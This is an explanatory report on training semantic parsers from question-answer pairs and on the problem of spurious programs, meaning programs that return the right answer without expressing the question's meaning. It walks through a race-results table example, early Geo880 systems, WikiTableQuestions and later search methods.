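# Learning semantic parsers from answers and the problem of spurious programs

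## Questions, programs and answers

A semantic parser maps a sentence, such as a question about a table, a request to a calendar or a statement about a picture, to a program that a computer can execute. The program is a short piece of formal code, often a database query, and running it gives the answer. Since about 2010, researchers have trained many of these parsers on questions and answers alone, because answers are usually easy to collect. The training procedure then has to find programs that lead from each question to its answer. But a program can give the right answer without expressing what the question means, and a training procedure that checks only the answer will still reward it.

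### From sentence to program

*Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (Liang, 2016) explains the idea with the question "What is the largest prime less than 10?" A parser should turn it into the program max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)), which takes the set of primes, keeps those below 10 and returns the largest. Running the program gives 7. Many papers use the term "logical form" for what this report calls a program.

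The *world* is the table, database, image description or scene on which a program runs, and the program's *denotation* is the result of running it on that world. For a question, the denotation is the answer. Distinguishing a program from its denotation separates understanding a question from knowing the facts. Liang points out that a person can understand the question about primes without working out the answer. Similarly, a program that expresses a question about a database still expresses it after someone updates the database, though its denotation may change.

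Programs are also compositional, meaning that a program's denotation follows from the denotations of its parts. "Primes" denotes {2, 3, 5, 7, 11, …}, its intersection with the numbers below 10 denotes {2, 3, 5, 7}, and the maximum of that set is 7. A computer can therefore build long programs out of short ones.

Liang divides a working system into five parts. An executor runs programs, and a grammar determines which programs the system can build for a given sentence. A model assigns each candidate a probability, a search procedure looks for candidates with high probability, and a learner adjusts the model to fit the training examples. The grammar can be crude. Liang's toy grammar has one rule that maps "largest" to the maximum and another that maps it to the minimum, so the learner has to use the training data to choose between them. In this case the answer alone is enough to rule out the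 minimum program, which returns 2 when the answer in the training example is 7.

### What a program costs and what an answer costs

The early statistical parsers learned from sentences paired with programs, handwritten by people who knew the formal language. According to Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, researchers turned to answers because non-experts can supply them. Geo880, which Liang describes as the dataset that drove the field for nearly a decade, has 880 questions about US geography with their database queries, while WikiTableQuestions, a 2015 collection of questions about Wikipedia tables with answers only, has 22,033.

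Another advantage of answers is that collecting them doesn't require a formal language that can express the question. In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) tried to write programs by hand for 300 WikiTableQuestions examples and succeeded on 84% of them. They failed on the rest for reasons such as odd table layouts, answers within running text, or knowledge missing from the tables, for instance that reaching a quarter-final is better than reaching the round of 16.

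Training on questions and answers without programs is a form of *weak supervision*. The program that links a question to its answer is then *latent*, meaning that it helps explain the data but does not appear in them.

How much labelling time weak supervision saves depends on the tools. Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, built an interface in which an annotator writes a program by picking the thing the question is about, picking a relation and adding filters. One expert labelled 50 questions both ways, taking 21 seconds per question to write the program and 82 seconds to give the answer. Answers probably took longer because a simple question can have many of them, and listing them all takes longer than composing the query that computes them. The same parser also performed better when trained on programs,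 with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 71.7, compared with 66.8 when trained on answers.

This is a real objection to the usual argument about cost, but a narrow one, because the questions were mostly simple, the annotators already knew the design of the knowledge base, and the interface could not handle heavily nested questions. On harder material, even experts' programs are often wrong. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited two collections of questions with hand-written queries in SQL, the standard database language. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples in one (BIRD Mini-Dev) and in 62.8% of the 121 they could check in the other (Spider 2.0-Snow). Some of these errors are in the question, such as an ambiguity, and others are in the program. For example, one question is about enrolment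 in grades 1 to 12, but the official query uses a column that includes kindergarten.

### A table of race results

Pasupat and Liang illustrate learning from answers with a small table of an athlete's results.

| Venue | Year | Event | Time | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2001 | 400m | 47.12 | 2nd |
| Finland | 2003 | 400m | 46.69 | 1st |
| Germany | 2005 | 400m | 46.62 | 11th |
| Thailand | 2007 | relay | 182.05 | 1st |
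| China | 2008 | relay | 180.32 | 7th |

The question is "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" and the answer is Thailand. A parser in training gets only the table, the question and the answer.

One program that expresses the question takes the rows with position 1st, picks the last of them and returns its venue. In Pasupat and Liang's notation it is R[Venue].argmax(Position.1st, Index), which runs from the inside out. Position.1st denotes two rows, the second (Finland) and the fourth (Thailand). Index gives each row's number in the table, and argmax keeps the row with the highest number, here the fourth. R[Venue] then returns that row's venue, Thailand.

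Replacing Index with Time gives R[Venue].argmax(Position.1st, Time), a program that appears in the slides for Pasupat and Liang's talk. It compares the two winning times, 46.69 and 182.05, keeps the row with the larger one, and again returns Thailand. The program finds the slowest win rather than the last one, and its answer is correct only because the later win happened to come in a relay, which takes about four times as long as a single 400 metres.

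A third variant keeps Index but picks the lowest value instead of the highest. It therefore finds the first win rather than the last and returns Finland. This doesn't match the given answer, so the mistake is immediately detectable.

One has to change the table to show that the program with Time is wrong. Suppose the winning time in Thailand had been 46.05 instead of 182.05. The last first-place finish was still in Thailand, and the program with Index still returns Thailand, but the program with Time now compares 46.69 with 46.05 and returns Finland.

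A program is *answer-correct* (often called "consistent" in papers) if its denotation equals the given answer. An answer-correct program is *correct* if it also expresses what the question means, and *spurious* if it does not. A program that is spurious for one question can be correct for another. The program with Time, for example, would be correct for "Where did the slowest 1st place finish occur?"

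| Program in words | Original table | Thailand's time changed to 46.05 | Status for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 1st-place rows, take the last; return its venue | Thailand | Thailand | correct |
| Of the 1st-place rows, take the one with the latest year; return its venue | Thailand | Thailand | correct |
| Of the 1st-place rows, take the one with the largest time; return its venue | Thailand | Finland | spurious |
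| Subtract 1 from the year in the last row; return the venue for that year | Thailand | Thailand | spurious |
| Of the 1st-place rows, take the first; return its venue | Finland | Finland | wrong answer |

The fourth program in the table, another of Pasupat and Liang's examples, ignores positions. It subtracts 1 from 2008 and finds Thailand in the row for 2007. Changing Thailand's time does not affect its answer. If the last row were dated 2009 instead, the program would look for a row from 2008 and find none. A single altered table can therefore catch one spurious program and miss another, which matters for the later methods that used altered tables to filter programs.

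Such accidents depend on the particular world. The slides use a shorter table, with rows only for 2003, 2005 and 2007, on which an even stranger program returns the right answer. It averages all the years, finds the row with that year, moves down one row and returns the venue. The average is 2005, and the venue in the next row is Thailand. On the five-row table the average is 2004.8, which matches no row, so the program finds nothing.

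### Many correct programs

Two of the programs above are correct. One uses the order of the rows and the other uses the years. They give the same answer on every table that lists its rows from oldest to newest, so a parser can learn either one for such tables. On a table that lists the newest results first, they give different answers, and "the last row" would be the wrong reading of "last". Other pairs of programs agree on every table, just as two different algebraic expressions can be equal for all values of their variables. A parser therefore needs to find only one program from a class of equivalent programs.

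These classes can be large, and so can the number of spurious programs. For the 14,152 training questions in WikiTableQuestions, Pasupat and Liang found an average of about 25,000 answer-correct programs per question, even with a limit on program size. They then grouped programs that gave the same results on 30 altered versions of the table, which left an average of 1,237 groups per question. If a question is unambiguous, at most one group should be correct. For the 252 questions where they had a hand-written program to compare with, the correct group held about 3,000 programs on average, but its size varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of about 8,000. Dividing 3,000 by 25,000 would not give the share of correct programs, because the two averages come from different sets of questions.

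### The learning problem

Each training example has a question *x*, a world *w* and an answer *y*. The parser defines a probability *p*(*z* | *x*) for every program *z* it can build, and training adjusts the numbers inside the model that determine these probabilities. (In some systems the probability depends on the world as well.) Since nobody has recorded the right *z*, the only available check is to run a candidate and compare. Write *R*(*z*) = 1 if running *z* on *w* gives exactly *y*, and *R*(*z*) = 0 otherwise. The probability that the parser answers the question correctly is then the total probability of all answer-correct programs:

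P(*y* | *x*, *w*) = Σ *R*(*z*) · *p*(*z* | *x*), summed over all programs *z*.

Training adjusts the parser to make the probability of the correct answer large across the examples. Suppose that a parser gives the program with Index a probability of 0.3, the program with Time 0.5 and the program that returns Finland 0.2. Its chance of answering Thailand is 0.8. Moving all the probability to either the program with Index or the program with Time raises that chance to 1, so the two outcomes are equally good for this example.

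The rest of the data can separate them. The word "last" will appear in questions about other tables, where taking the last row still gives the right answer but taking the largest time mostly does not. The first parsers trained on answers, between 2010 and 2013, showed that this can be enough in small domains. But a parser may also learn the wrong reading. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) describes a scene in which a man in a yellow hat has to move to the left of a woman in blue. A spurious program reaches the correct final scene by moving whoever wears a red shirt to position 1. A parser trained on this program learns to connect "man in the yellow hat" with red shirts.

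The same all-or-nothing signal is used today to train large language models to write SQL. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) measured an average false positive rate of 32.8% in this setting.

The sum above runs over every program the parser can build, which is usually too many for a computer to go through. For the scenes with hats and shirts, Guu and colleagues put the number of well-formed programs above 10^15. The usual substitute is *beam search*, which builds programs piece by piece. At each step it extends every partial program it holds by every possible next piece, scores the results with the current model, and keeps only a fixed number of the best. At the end it runs the complete programs and checks which give the answer. Liang gives 200 as a typical number of candidates, and warns that the method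 does not guarantee finding the ones with the highest scores. If a partial program scores badly early on, the search loses it and every program it could have built from it. For example, if a search on the race table drops "rows with position 1st" from the beam, it can no longer build the correct program with Index, but it may still reach Thailand by subtracting 1 from 2008.

Goldman and colleagues name two difficulties in learning from answers, and a survey by Lee, Gottschlich and Roth (2021), *Toward Code Generation*, lists much the same pair. The first is finding any program that returns the right answer among so many candidates. The second is telling the correct programs from the spurious ones among those the search finds. Goldman and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the second problem had so far attracted less attention. This problem is worst when few answers are possible. If a statement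 can only be true or false, a program unrelated to it can easily return the right value.

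## The first parsers trained on answers, 2010 to 2013

The first parsers trained on answers worked mostly with small databases, such as the US geography facts behind Geo880. Their training was circular because a parser learns from programs that give the right answer, but can find such programs only if it can already parse some questions. To get started, the early systems relied on hand-written hints about vocabulary and strict rules about which pieces of a program could be combined.

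### Learning from a yes-or-no signal

Clarke, Goldwasser and colleagues (2010), in *Driving Semantic Parsing from the World's Response*, trained their parser using questions and a function that checks answers. For "What is the largest state that borders Texas?", the parser might propose the program largest(state(next_to(texas))). This program returns New Mexico, which matches the given answer, so the function returns +1. The function returns −1 for any other result.

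To propose a program, the parser matches words in the question to symbols of the query language (such as "borders" to next_to) and decides which symbol is the argument of which. It scores each decision with a weighted sum of features, such as the similarity between a word and a symbol's usual names, or the distance between two words in the sentence's grammatical structure. It then uses integer linear programming, a standard method for optimising choices under fixed rules, to find the combination with the highest total score. The rules exclude many programs, for example by allowing the length function to accept only rivers.

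Clarke and colleagues tried two algorithms for adjusting the weights. Both start by picking the best program for each training question under the current weights, running it, and recording whether its answer is correct.

The direct algorithm stores every proposed program as an example, labelled +1 or −1, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's weights become the parser's new weights, and the cycle repeats until it produces no new examples.

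The aggressive algorithm discards the programs labelled −1. If a program gives the right answer, the algorithm stores it as the target for that question, replacing any earlier one. It then trains the parser to score the stored program above every other program for the same question. It repeats these steps until the stored programs stop changing.

The aggressive algorithm learns more from each right answer, because it trains the parser to prefer one program over all the rest. The risk is that the stored program may be spurious. Training then pushes the correct program down along with the wrong ones, and the stored program changes only if the parser later proposes a different one that also gives the right answer. The direct algorithm would also label the spurious program +1, but it would not count the correct program as a mistake unless that program had returned a wrong answer.

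Clarke and colleagues trained on 250 Geo880 questions and tested on another 250. The direct algorithm reached 69.2% accuracy on the test questions and the aggressive one 73.2%, while the same parser trained on annotated programs reached 80.4%. On the training set, both algorithms correctly answered the same 66.8% of questions, only the aggressive one answered another 16%, and only the direct one another 8.8%.

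The parser started with a small lexicon, averaging 1.42 words per function, and a dictionary of related words to cover what the lexicon missed. Clarke and colleagues also set the starting weights by hand, guided by the answer signal on the training questions. With these weights alone, the parser answered 22.2% of the training questions correctly. Both algorithms need such a start because they run only the highest-scoring program for each question, so a correct program ranked second contributes nothing to training.

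### Programs as latent variables

In *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics*, Liang, Jordan and Klein (2011) loosened this requirement by keeping many candidate programs for each question and learning from all those that gave the right answer. They also designed a new kind of program to make the search easier.

Their programs are trees. Each node holds a predicate, such as *city* or *major*, and each edge represents a relation between two nodes. For "major city in California", the root is *city*. One branch leads to *major*, and another leads to *loc* (a list of places and what contains them) and then to *California*. To run the tree, a computer starts at the leaves. It finds the places that *loc* lists in California, finds the things that are major, and keeps the cities that belong to both sets, including San Francisco and Los Angeles. The running time grows only in proportion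 to the number of nodes and the size of the sets.

Such a tree looks much like a diagram of the sentence's grammar, so the parser can build it from the words with few rearrangements. Superlatives and words like "every" or "no" are harder, because they can affect more of the sentence than the phrase they are attached to. For example, "most" in "state bordering the most states" is next to the second "states" but compares the states named by the first word. The notation lets the parser mark a node low in the tree and carry out the comparison higher up.

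The parser builds candidates for short stretches of the question and combines them into candidates for longer stretches. A deliberately loose list of triggers determines which predicates a word may introduce. Any common noun can introduce *city*, *state*, *river* and so on, so at first the parser does not link the word "city" to *city* in particular. The parser can also insert a predicate that no word introduces, such as *loc* in "California cities".

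Many of the resulting trees are nonsense, for example one that compares a state with the number 3. To filter these out, the parser runs each tree on a simplified database in which types replace the actual values, so that Alaska becomes "some state", and rejects any tree that returns an empty set. It keeps the tree for "states that border Alaska" because a state can border a state. The same test on the real database would reject that tree, because the question is sensible but its answer is empty.

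### The objective and the training loop

A log-linear model assigns probabilities to the remaining trees. It counts features of the question *x* and tree *z*, such as "the word 'area' introduces the predicate *area*" or "*city* is linked to *loc*", and collects the counts in a vector φ(*x*, *z*). A vector θ holds one weight per feature. The probability is

*p*(*z* | *x*) = exp(θ · φ(*x*, *z*)) / Σ exp(θ · φ(*x*, *z*′)), where the sum runs over all candidate trees *z*′.

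Training looks for the weights that maximise

O(θ) = Σ log [ Σ *R*(*z*) · *p*(*z* | *x*) ] − λ‖θ‖².

The outer sum runs over the training questions, and the inner sum runs over the candidate trees for each question. The expression in brackets is the probability of a right answer. The last term discourages very large weights. This approach is called *maximum marginal likelihood* (MML) because it sums, or marginalises, over the programs, which are missing from the training data. Because of the logarithm, doubling the probability of a right answer from 1% to 2% counts as much as doubling it from 40% to 80%. Each update favours programs that give the right answer, including spurious ones, in proportion to the probability they already have.

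The inner sum is too large to compute exactly. Dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by reusing the solutions to its parts, can add up the probabilities of all trees but not of only those with the right answer, because one has to run a whole tree to know what it returns. Liang and colleagues therefore used beam search, keeping the 100 highest-scoring trees for each stretch of the question.

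Training alternates between two steps for five rounds. First, the parser uses its current weights to fill the beams for every question. Then the numerical optimiser L-BFGS adjusts the weights to raise the objective, treating the trees in the beams as if they were the only ones. Each round skips questions with no answer-correct tree in the beam. This procedure is not guaranteed to settle on a good solution.

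All weights started at zero, so the first search was unguided. Its beams contained a tree that gave the right answer for 29% of the training questions. Learning from these trees raised the share to 66% and then to 95% over the next few rounds. The parser therefore learned first from the easy questions, meaning those for which it found any tree, correct or spurious, that gave the right answer.

To answer a new question, the trained parser adds up the probabilities of all trees in the beam that return the same answer, then picks the answer with the highest total.

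### How they compared with parsers trained on programs

Liang and colleagues described the system at greater length in a 2013 journal article with the same title. The article includes an experiment with the same 250 training and 250 test questions that Clarke and colleagues had used.

| Parser | Trained on | Right answers on the test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no signal, direct algorithm | answers | 69.2% |
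| Yes-or-no signal, aggressive algorithm | answers | 73.2% |
| Same parser as in the two rows above | programs | 80.4% |
| Tree-shaped programs, basic triggers | answers | 84.0% |
| Tree-shaped programs, extra triggers | answers | 87.6% |

The extra triggers are 22 hand-picked words, each tied to one predicate, such as "large" to *size*. With them, the parser doesn't have to learn what the most common words mean.

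On the larger standard split of Geo880, with 600 training and 280 test questions, Liang and colleagues reported answering 88.6% of test questions correctly with the basic triggers and 91.1% with the extra ones. The best earlier parser, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues had trained on annotated programs in 2010, answered 88.9% correctly. On JOBS, a set of 640 questions about job postings, the two versions scored 91.4% and 95.0%, while the best program-trained parser they were compared with scored about 80%. The JOBS comparison is less exact because the older figure is the percentage of correct programs, not correct answers.

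These results showed that a parser trained without annotated programs could answer questions as well as the best parsers trained with them. They don't show how often its programs were correct. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' parser, which was trained on programs, produced the right program for 88.2% of the test questions, nearly the same as its share of right answers, so its wrong programs rarely gave right answers on Geo880. This may not hold for a parser trained on answers, because that training favours wrong programs that happen to return the right answer.

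### Other substitutes for the program

Other researchers replaced the annotated program with evidence other than an answer. Artzi and Zettlemoyer (2011), in *Bootstrapping Semantic Parsers from Conversations*, used the later turns of a conversation to learn what the original request had meant. When a flight-booking system misunderstands a request, it usually asks follow-up questions and confirms details ("leaving Atlanta"). Since the system generated its own turns from templates, scripts could recover their meanings. The learner scored programs higher if their details matched the later confirmations, and penalised implausible ones, such as a flight with two origins.

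They tested on logs from two booking systems and compared the parser's output with hand-written programs. On logs from the BBN system, which asked narrow questions about one flight at a time, the parser's F1 score for exact matches was 0.79, close to the 0.82 of a parser trained on annotated programs. On logs from the more open-ended Lucent system, the scores were 0.56 and 0.69. One reason was that the Lucent system almost never recognized arrival times. Users often gave up and worked out a suitable departure time instead, so the rest of the conversation gave no evidence of what they had first asked for.

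*Weakly Supervised Learning of Semantic Parsers for Mapping Instructions to Actions* (Artzi and Zettlemoyer, 2013) describes a parser that learned to follow directions for walking through a simulated building, such as "move forward twice to the chair". The parser started from 141 hand-labelled word entries and learned the rest. It was trained on either the whole path that a person took or just the final position. It carried out 77.6% of the test instructions correctly after training on final positions alone, compared with 78.6% after training on whole paths.

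Artzi and Zettlemoyer also wrote programs by hand for 105 sentences and checked for exact matches. The parser trained on final positions produced the expected program for 44% of them, and the one trained on paths for 51%. A wrong program can still end in the right place. If the chair is two steps ahead, for example, the program "move forward twice" reaches it without representing the chair. However, the gap between 77.6% and 44% does not measure how many programs were spurious, because the two figures come from test sets of different sizes and an exact match also fails when a program differs from the expected one only in wording. Artzi and Zettlemoyer attributed the gap to the complexity of their programs and to redundancy in the instructions.

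Krishnamurthy and Mitchell (2012), in *Weakly Supervised Training of Semantic Parsers*, trained a parser without labelled sentences. They combined Freebase, a large public database of facts, with 2.5 million pairings of web sentences and the entities they mention. If Freebase lists a relation between two entities, some of the sentences that mention both probably express it. The parser handled 77 relations and reached 80% precision and 56% recall on a small set of queries with hand-written programs.

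By 2013, researchers were also training parsers on question-answer pairs for Freebase, which has far more relations than a geography database. According to Lee and colleagues, a parser by Kwiatkowski and colleagues first turns the question into a program that isn't tied to a particular database, then matches the program's parts to the relations of the target database. This improved accuracy by nine percentage points on an existing set of Freebase questions.

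In the same year, Berant and colleagues released WebQuestions, a dataset of 5,810 questions taken from Google's search suggestions, with answers that crowd workers found in Freebase. They trained their parser on these answers instead of programs and reported an accuracy of 31.4%. This was far below the results on Geo880, though most of the WebQuestions questions need only one or two relations. The main difficulty was finding the right relation among thousands.

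### Why spurious programs did limited harm

None of these systems had a special defence against spurious programs during training. They mostly did well in the small domains anyway, probably because the parser had few programs to choose from and many chances to test each reading of a word.

Several restrictions limited the number of candidates. Clarke and colleagues' parser considered about 13 symbols per word, and its type rules removed many of the combinations. Liang and colleagues' parser had 43 predicates for Geo880, not counting the names of places and other values. Even without learning, an older system called PRECISE answered 88% of the questions in JOBS by matching words to the database and checking types.

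The questions were also repetitive. Geo880 uses only 280 different words, so most words appear in many questions about the same database. A parser that maps "area" to *population* may get one answer right by luck, but it will soon get another wrong, such as the answer to "What is the area of Texas?" Liang and colleagues found that about 300 training questions were enough to reach around 80% accuracy.

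Their parser could still learn the wrong meaning for a rare word. It learned that "sparse" means *elevation*, because Alaska is both the most sparsely populated state and the one with the highest elevation. A program that finds the highest state therefore correctly answers a question about the most sparsely populated one, and the training data held too little evidence to correct the mistake.

The original JOBS database made it easy for a wrong program to give the right answer. Nearly half the questions have an empty answer because no job meets the criteria, so any program whose conditions no job can meet would count as right on them. Liang and colleagues replaced the database with a random one of 100 jobs, in which each job has each possible property with probability 0.8. A program that looks for jobs at IBM and one that looks for jobs using Java agree on a given job if both include it or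 both leave it out, which has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The probability that they agree on all 100 jobs is 0.68¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10¹⁷. The jobs are unrealistic, since one job can have several employers, but a right answer is now much stronger evidence that the program is correct.

### Open tables

In 2015, Pasupat and Liang released WikiTableQuestions, which removed most of these restrictions. They selected 2,108 Wikipedia tables with at least eight rows and five columns, on any subject, and asked crowd workers to write questions about them. Prompts encouraged questions that require comparing, counting or calculating. Other workers then answered the questions, and Pasupat and Liang kept those that at least two workers answered the same way.

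The test tables do not appear in training, so a parser has to answer questions about columns it has never seen, and nobody can write a lexicon for them in advance. Pasupat and Liang's parser handled this by letting a program include columns and operations that no word in the question introduces. For instance, no word in the question about the athlete's last first-place finish refers to the column Venue, but the parser can still try it. For the same reason, it can also try subtracting 1 from the year in the last row, although no word in the question refers to subtraction.

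There is also less evidence to rule out a wrong reading. Each table comes with only a few questions, and a column that appears in one table may never appear again. Many answers are a single cell or a small number, which unrelated programs can easily produce, whereas the answer to a Geo880 question is often a particular set of states or rivers. Pasupat and Liang's parser answered 37.1% of the test questions correctly.

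## Searching for programs that give the right answer

On open tables, a parser has to search without most of the restrictions that kept the number of candidates small for Geo880. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. *Logical Parsing from Natural Language Based on a Neural Translation Model* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied a toy version of the problem with expressions such as "five plus three times two", built from the numbers one to five and four arithmetic operations. There are 100 such expressions with two numbers, 2,000 with three and 40,000 with four, since each extra operation and number multiplies the total by 20. The number of table programs grows in the same way, because any column, table entry or operation could be the next piece.

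A search therefore has to skip most programs or handle many of them at once. The method it uses determines whether it finds a correct program for training and how many spurious ones it finds too.

### The floating parser

In *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, Pasupat and Liang (2015) called their parser for open tables a *floating parser*, because columns and operations can enter a program without matching any word in the question. Only table entries, numbers and dates have to match. The parser therefore records only a partial program's category, such as a set of rows or a set of values, and its size, roughly the number of rules used to build it, and not which words it covers. All partial programs with the same category and size go into one *cell* (a parsing term unrelated to table cells).

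The parser fills the cells in order of size by applying its rules to smaller partial programs. It keeps the 200 highest-scoring partial programs in each cell. It throws out partial programs that combine incompatible types, return nothing, or select the largest member of a set that has only one member. Throwing these out saves time and leaves more of the beam for useful programs.

The search had to be free to combine operations. When Pasupat and Liang allowed only lookups and counting, it found a program that gave the right answer for 34.4% of the development questions, and the parser answered 23.6% correctly. With all the rules, the search found such a program for 76.7% of the questions, and the parser answered 37.0% correctly.

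But this freedom also puts more partial programs in competition for the beam, which makes it easier to lose one such as "rows with position 1st" on the race table. It competes with every other partial program of its category and size, and its score can depend only on what the parser has built so far. The parser may have learned that "last" often goes with argmax, but that doesn't raise the score yet because argmax enters the program later. The parser also can't compare the answer's type with the word "where", because there is no final answer yet. If 200 other partial programs score higher, the parser drops this one, even if the complete program would have scored well.

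### Dynamic programming on denotations

In 2016, Pasupat and Liang introduced *dynamic programming on denotations*, a search that avoids this loss by merging partial programs instead of ranking them. It labels each cell with a denotation as well as a category and a size, and the cell holds all partial programs that match all three. The method relies on the number of different results growing much more slowly than the number of programs. Even the 100 arithmetic expressions with two numbers have only 34 different values.

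Merging is safe only if the result of every rule depends solely on the denotations of its arguments. The rule "return the venue of these rows" meets this condition because it gives Thailand for the fourth row of the race table no matter which program found that row. A rule that returns the longer of two programs would violate it, since two programs with the same denotation can differ in length.

The following table shows how two programs for "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" reach the same cell, one by finding the last win and the other by finding the first relay.

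| Size | Last win | Denotation | First relay | Denotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1st | 1st | relay | relay |
| 1 | rows with this position | rows 2 and 4 | rows with this event | rows 4 and 5 |
| 2 | pair each row with itself | 2→row 2, 4→row 4 | pair each row with itself | 4→row 4, 5→row 5 |
| 3 | replace the second item with the row number | 2→2, 4→4 | replace the second item with the row number | 4→4, 5→5 |
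| 4 | keep the row with the highest number | row 4 | keep the row with the lowest number | row 4 |
| 5 | return its venue | Thailand | return its venue | Thailand |

Steps 2 and 3 link each row to the number that argmax or argmin will compare. At size 4, both programs belong in the cell labelled (set, 4, {row 4}).

In the first pass, the search keeps only one program per cell. Suppose it builds the program for the first relay before the one for the last win. When it builds the second program, the cell is already occupied, so it discards that program but records which cells and which rule produced it. Discarding the program loses nothing, because any rule the search could apply to it gives the same result for the one it kept.

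After filling all cells up to a maximum size, the search finds those whose denotation is Thailand and traces back every combination of cells and rules that leads to them. In the second pass, it fills only the cells along these paths, but with all their programs. It skips the cell for programs of the maximum size that return Finland, for example, because they cannot become part of a larger program. Both the last win and the first relay reappear, and the search ends with every program that the rules can build within the size limit and that returns the right answer.

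For each training question in WikiTableQuestions, the first pass produced about 153,000 cells on average. Tracing back from the answer left about 2,000, which contained the roughly 25,000 programs, mentioned earlier, that give the right answer. Pasupat and Liang found their own hand-written program among these for 76% of the first 300 questions, or about nine in ten of the questions for which they had written one. Beam search guided by a trained model found the hand-written program in only 53.7% of cases.

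This measures whether the list contains the correct program, not whether a parser can pick it out. The search uses the question only to match names, dates and numbers, so it would produce the same list for "Where did the slowest 1st place finish occur?", which has the same answer and mentions the same table entry.

Pasupat and Liang also had to restrict some rules to keep the lists manageable. For instance, they didn't let programs count a set with a single member. The result would always be 1, so almost any way of finding one row would become a spurious program for a question whose answer is 1. The method also needs the answer in advance, so it can only supply programs for training, not parse new questions.

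### Reusing the shapes of earlier programs

Pasupat and Liang's search starts from scratch for every question. *Macro Grammars and Holistic Triggering for Efficient Semantic Parsing* (Zhang, Pasupat and Liang, 2017) made a beam search faster by reusing what the search had found for similar questions.

Their example is "Who ranked right after Turkey?", asked about a medal table in which Sweden comes below Turkey. The correct program finds Turkey in the Nation column, moves down one row and returns the nation there. Replacing the column and the name with empty slots leaves a *macro*: find an entry in some column, move down one row and return the entry in the same column. Another question, "Who took office right after Uriah Forrest?", fits the same macro with a different column and name.

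For each training question, the parser looks up the 40 most similar questions for which it already has an answer-correct program. It measures similarity by how many words must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one question into the other, ignoring rare nouns and words like "the". It then builds programs using only the macros from those 40 questions. If none gives the right answer, the parser searches the full grammar until it finds an answer-correct program or reaches a limit of 5,000 candidates. If it finds one, it stores the program's macro. During the first of three passes through the data, the parser went back to the full grammar for roughly 30% of the questions. Later passes used only the stored macros.

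The macros reduced the average number of partial programs per question from 13,700 to 1,300 and made training 11 times faster. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 42.7% to 43.7% on the test questions and from 40.6% to 40.4% on the development questions.

A macro can also come from a spurious program, and the parser will then try the same wrong shape on similar questions. Zhang and colleagues examined the 34 most frequent of the parser's 123 stored macros and could explain 29. One of the other five counts the rows that contain a column's most common entry. That count is often small, so it can easily match an answer by chance.

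### Type constraints

By 2017, many parsers used neural networks that write a program from left to right, one symbol at a time. A plain network of this kind can write any symbol after any other, even when the combination makes no sense. *Neural Symbolic Machines*, a system described in 2016, runs partial programs during the search and uses the results to rule out invalid continuations.

*Neural Semantic Parsing with Type Constraints for Semi-Structured Tables* (Krishnamurthy, Dasigi and Gardner, 2017) instead uses a network that builds programs by choosing grammar rules. Each gap in an unfinished program has a type, such as table entries, rows or numbers, and the network can choose only rules that produce that type.

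For "Which athlete was from South Korea after the year 2010?", the network starts with a gap for table entries. It replaces this gap with one for a function that takes rows and returns entries, and another for the rows. The Athlete column can serve as the function. "South Korea" is an entry, so it cannot fill the gap for rows, but the Nation column can turn it into the rows that contain it. The network then combines these rows with those for years after 2010.

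The parser with types answered 42.7% of the development questions, compared with 31.3% for an otherwise similar network that wrote programs as plain sequences of symbols. Only 7.4% of the plain network's programs failed to run, so preventing such failures doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggested that the plain network also had to use some of its capacity to learn the type rules.

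Types rule out nonsense, but a spurious program can still be well typed. The program for the first relay takes rows and returns a venue, as the correct program does. Types also don't solve the problem of finding programs to train on. An earlier kind of parser might generate 300 candidates for each question during training, run them all and learn from the answer-correct ones, but this required too much computation for a neural network. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore ran dynamic programming on denotations before training and kept the 100 shortest answer-correct programs for each question. They then trained the network on these lists with maximum marginal likelihood (MML), using a beam of only five programs.

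### Searching through states of the world

Some tasks need programs so long that it isn't feasible to list all the possible ones. The scenes with coloured hats and shirts come from SCONE, a dataset in which a parser carries out several instructions in a row. SCONE also includes Alchemy, about beakers of coloured chemicals, and Tangram, about arrangements of shapes. Muhlgay, Herzig and Berant (2018), in *Value-based Search in Execution Space for Mapping Instructions to Programs*, trained parsers on sequences of up to five instructions, giving them only the world's starting and final states, so a program received no reward until it got every step right.

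Their search also merges partial programs, but a model guides the search. A search state consists of the current instruction, the current world, the values computed so far and the actions already taken. If the person in the yellow hat also wears a red shirt, for example, "the position of the yellow hat" and "the position of the red shirt" lead to the same state. In the part of SCONE with people, the states explored for one training example represented about 144,000 partial programs on average, whereas an ordinary beam of the same size held 32.

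The search ranks each state by the sum of two numbers. The first is the probability that the parser reaches the state, added up over all the partial programs in the beam that lead there. The second is an estimate of the probability that the parser will get from this state to the right final world. A separate neural network, called a value network or critic, makes this estimate from the state and the target world.

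Suppose the parser reaches one state with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.05, and the critic estimates the chances of finishing correctly from them at 0.01 and 0.4 respectively. Ordinary beam search uses only the parser's probabilities, so it ranks the first state higher. The new search adds the critic's estimates, giving scores of 0.21 and 0.45, so it ranks the second state higher. This lets training reach correct programs to which the parser still gives a low probability. For new instructions the target world is unknown, so the trained parser uses ordinary beam search without the critic.

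Muhlgay and colleagues also tried a simpler way to use the target. They trained an "expert" parser that takes the target world as an extra input, then trained the real parser on the programs the expert found. The table gives average accuracy over six runs on test examples with five instructions.

| Search used in training | People | Alchemy | Tangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 32 programs | 7.2% | 33.2% | 16.8% |
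| Beam search, 64 programs | 12.3% | 36.3% | 25.8% |
| Expert given the target world | 1.6% | 23.1% | 1.2% |
| States ranked with the critic, beam of 32 | 28.2% | 64.8% | 43.0% |

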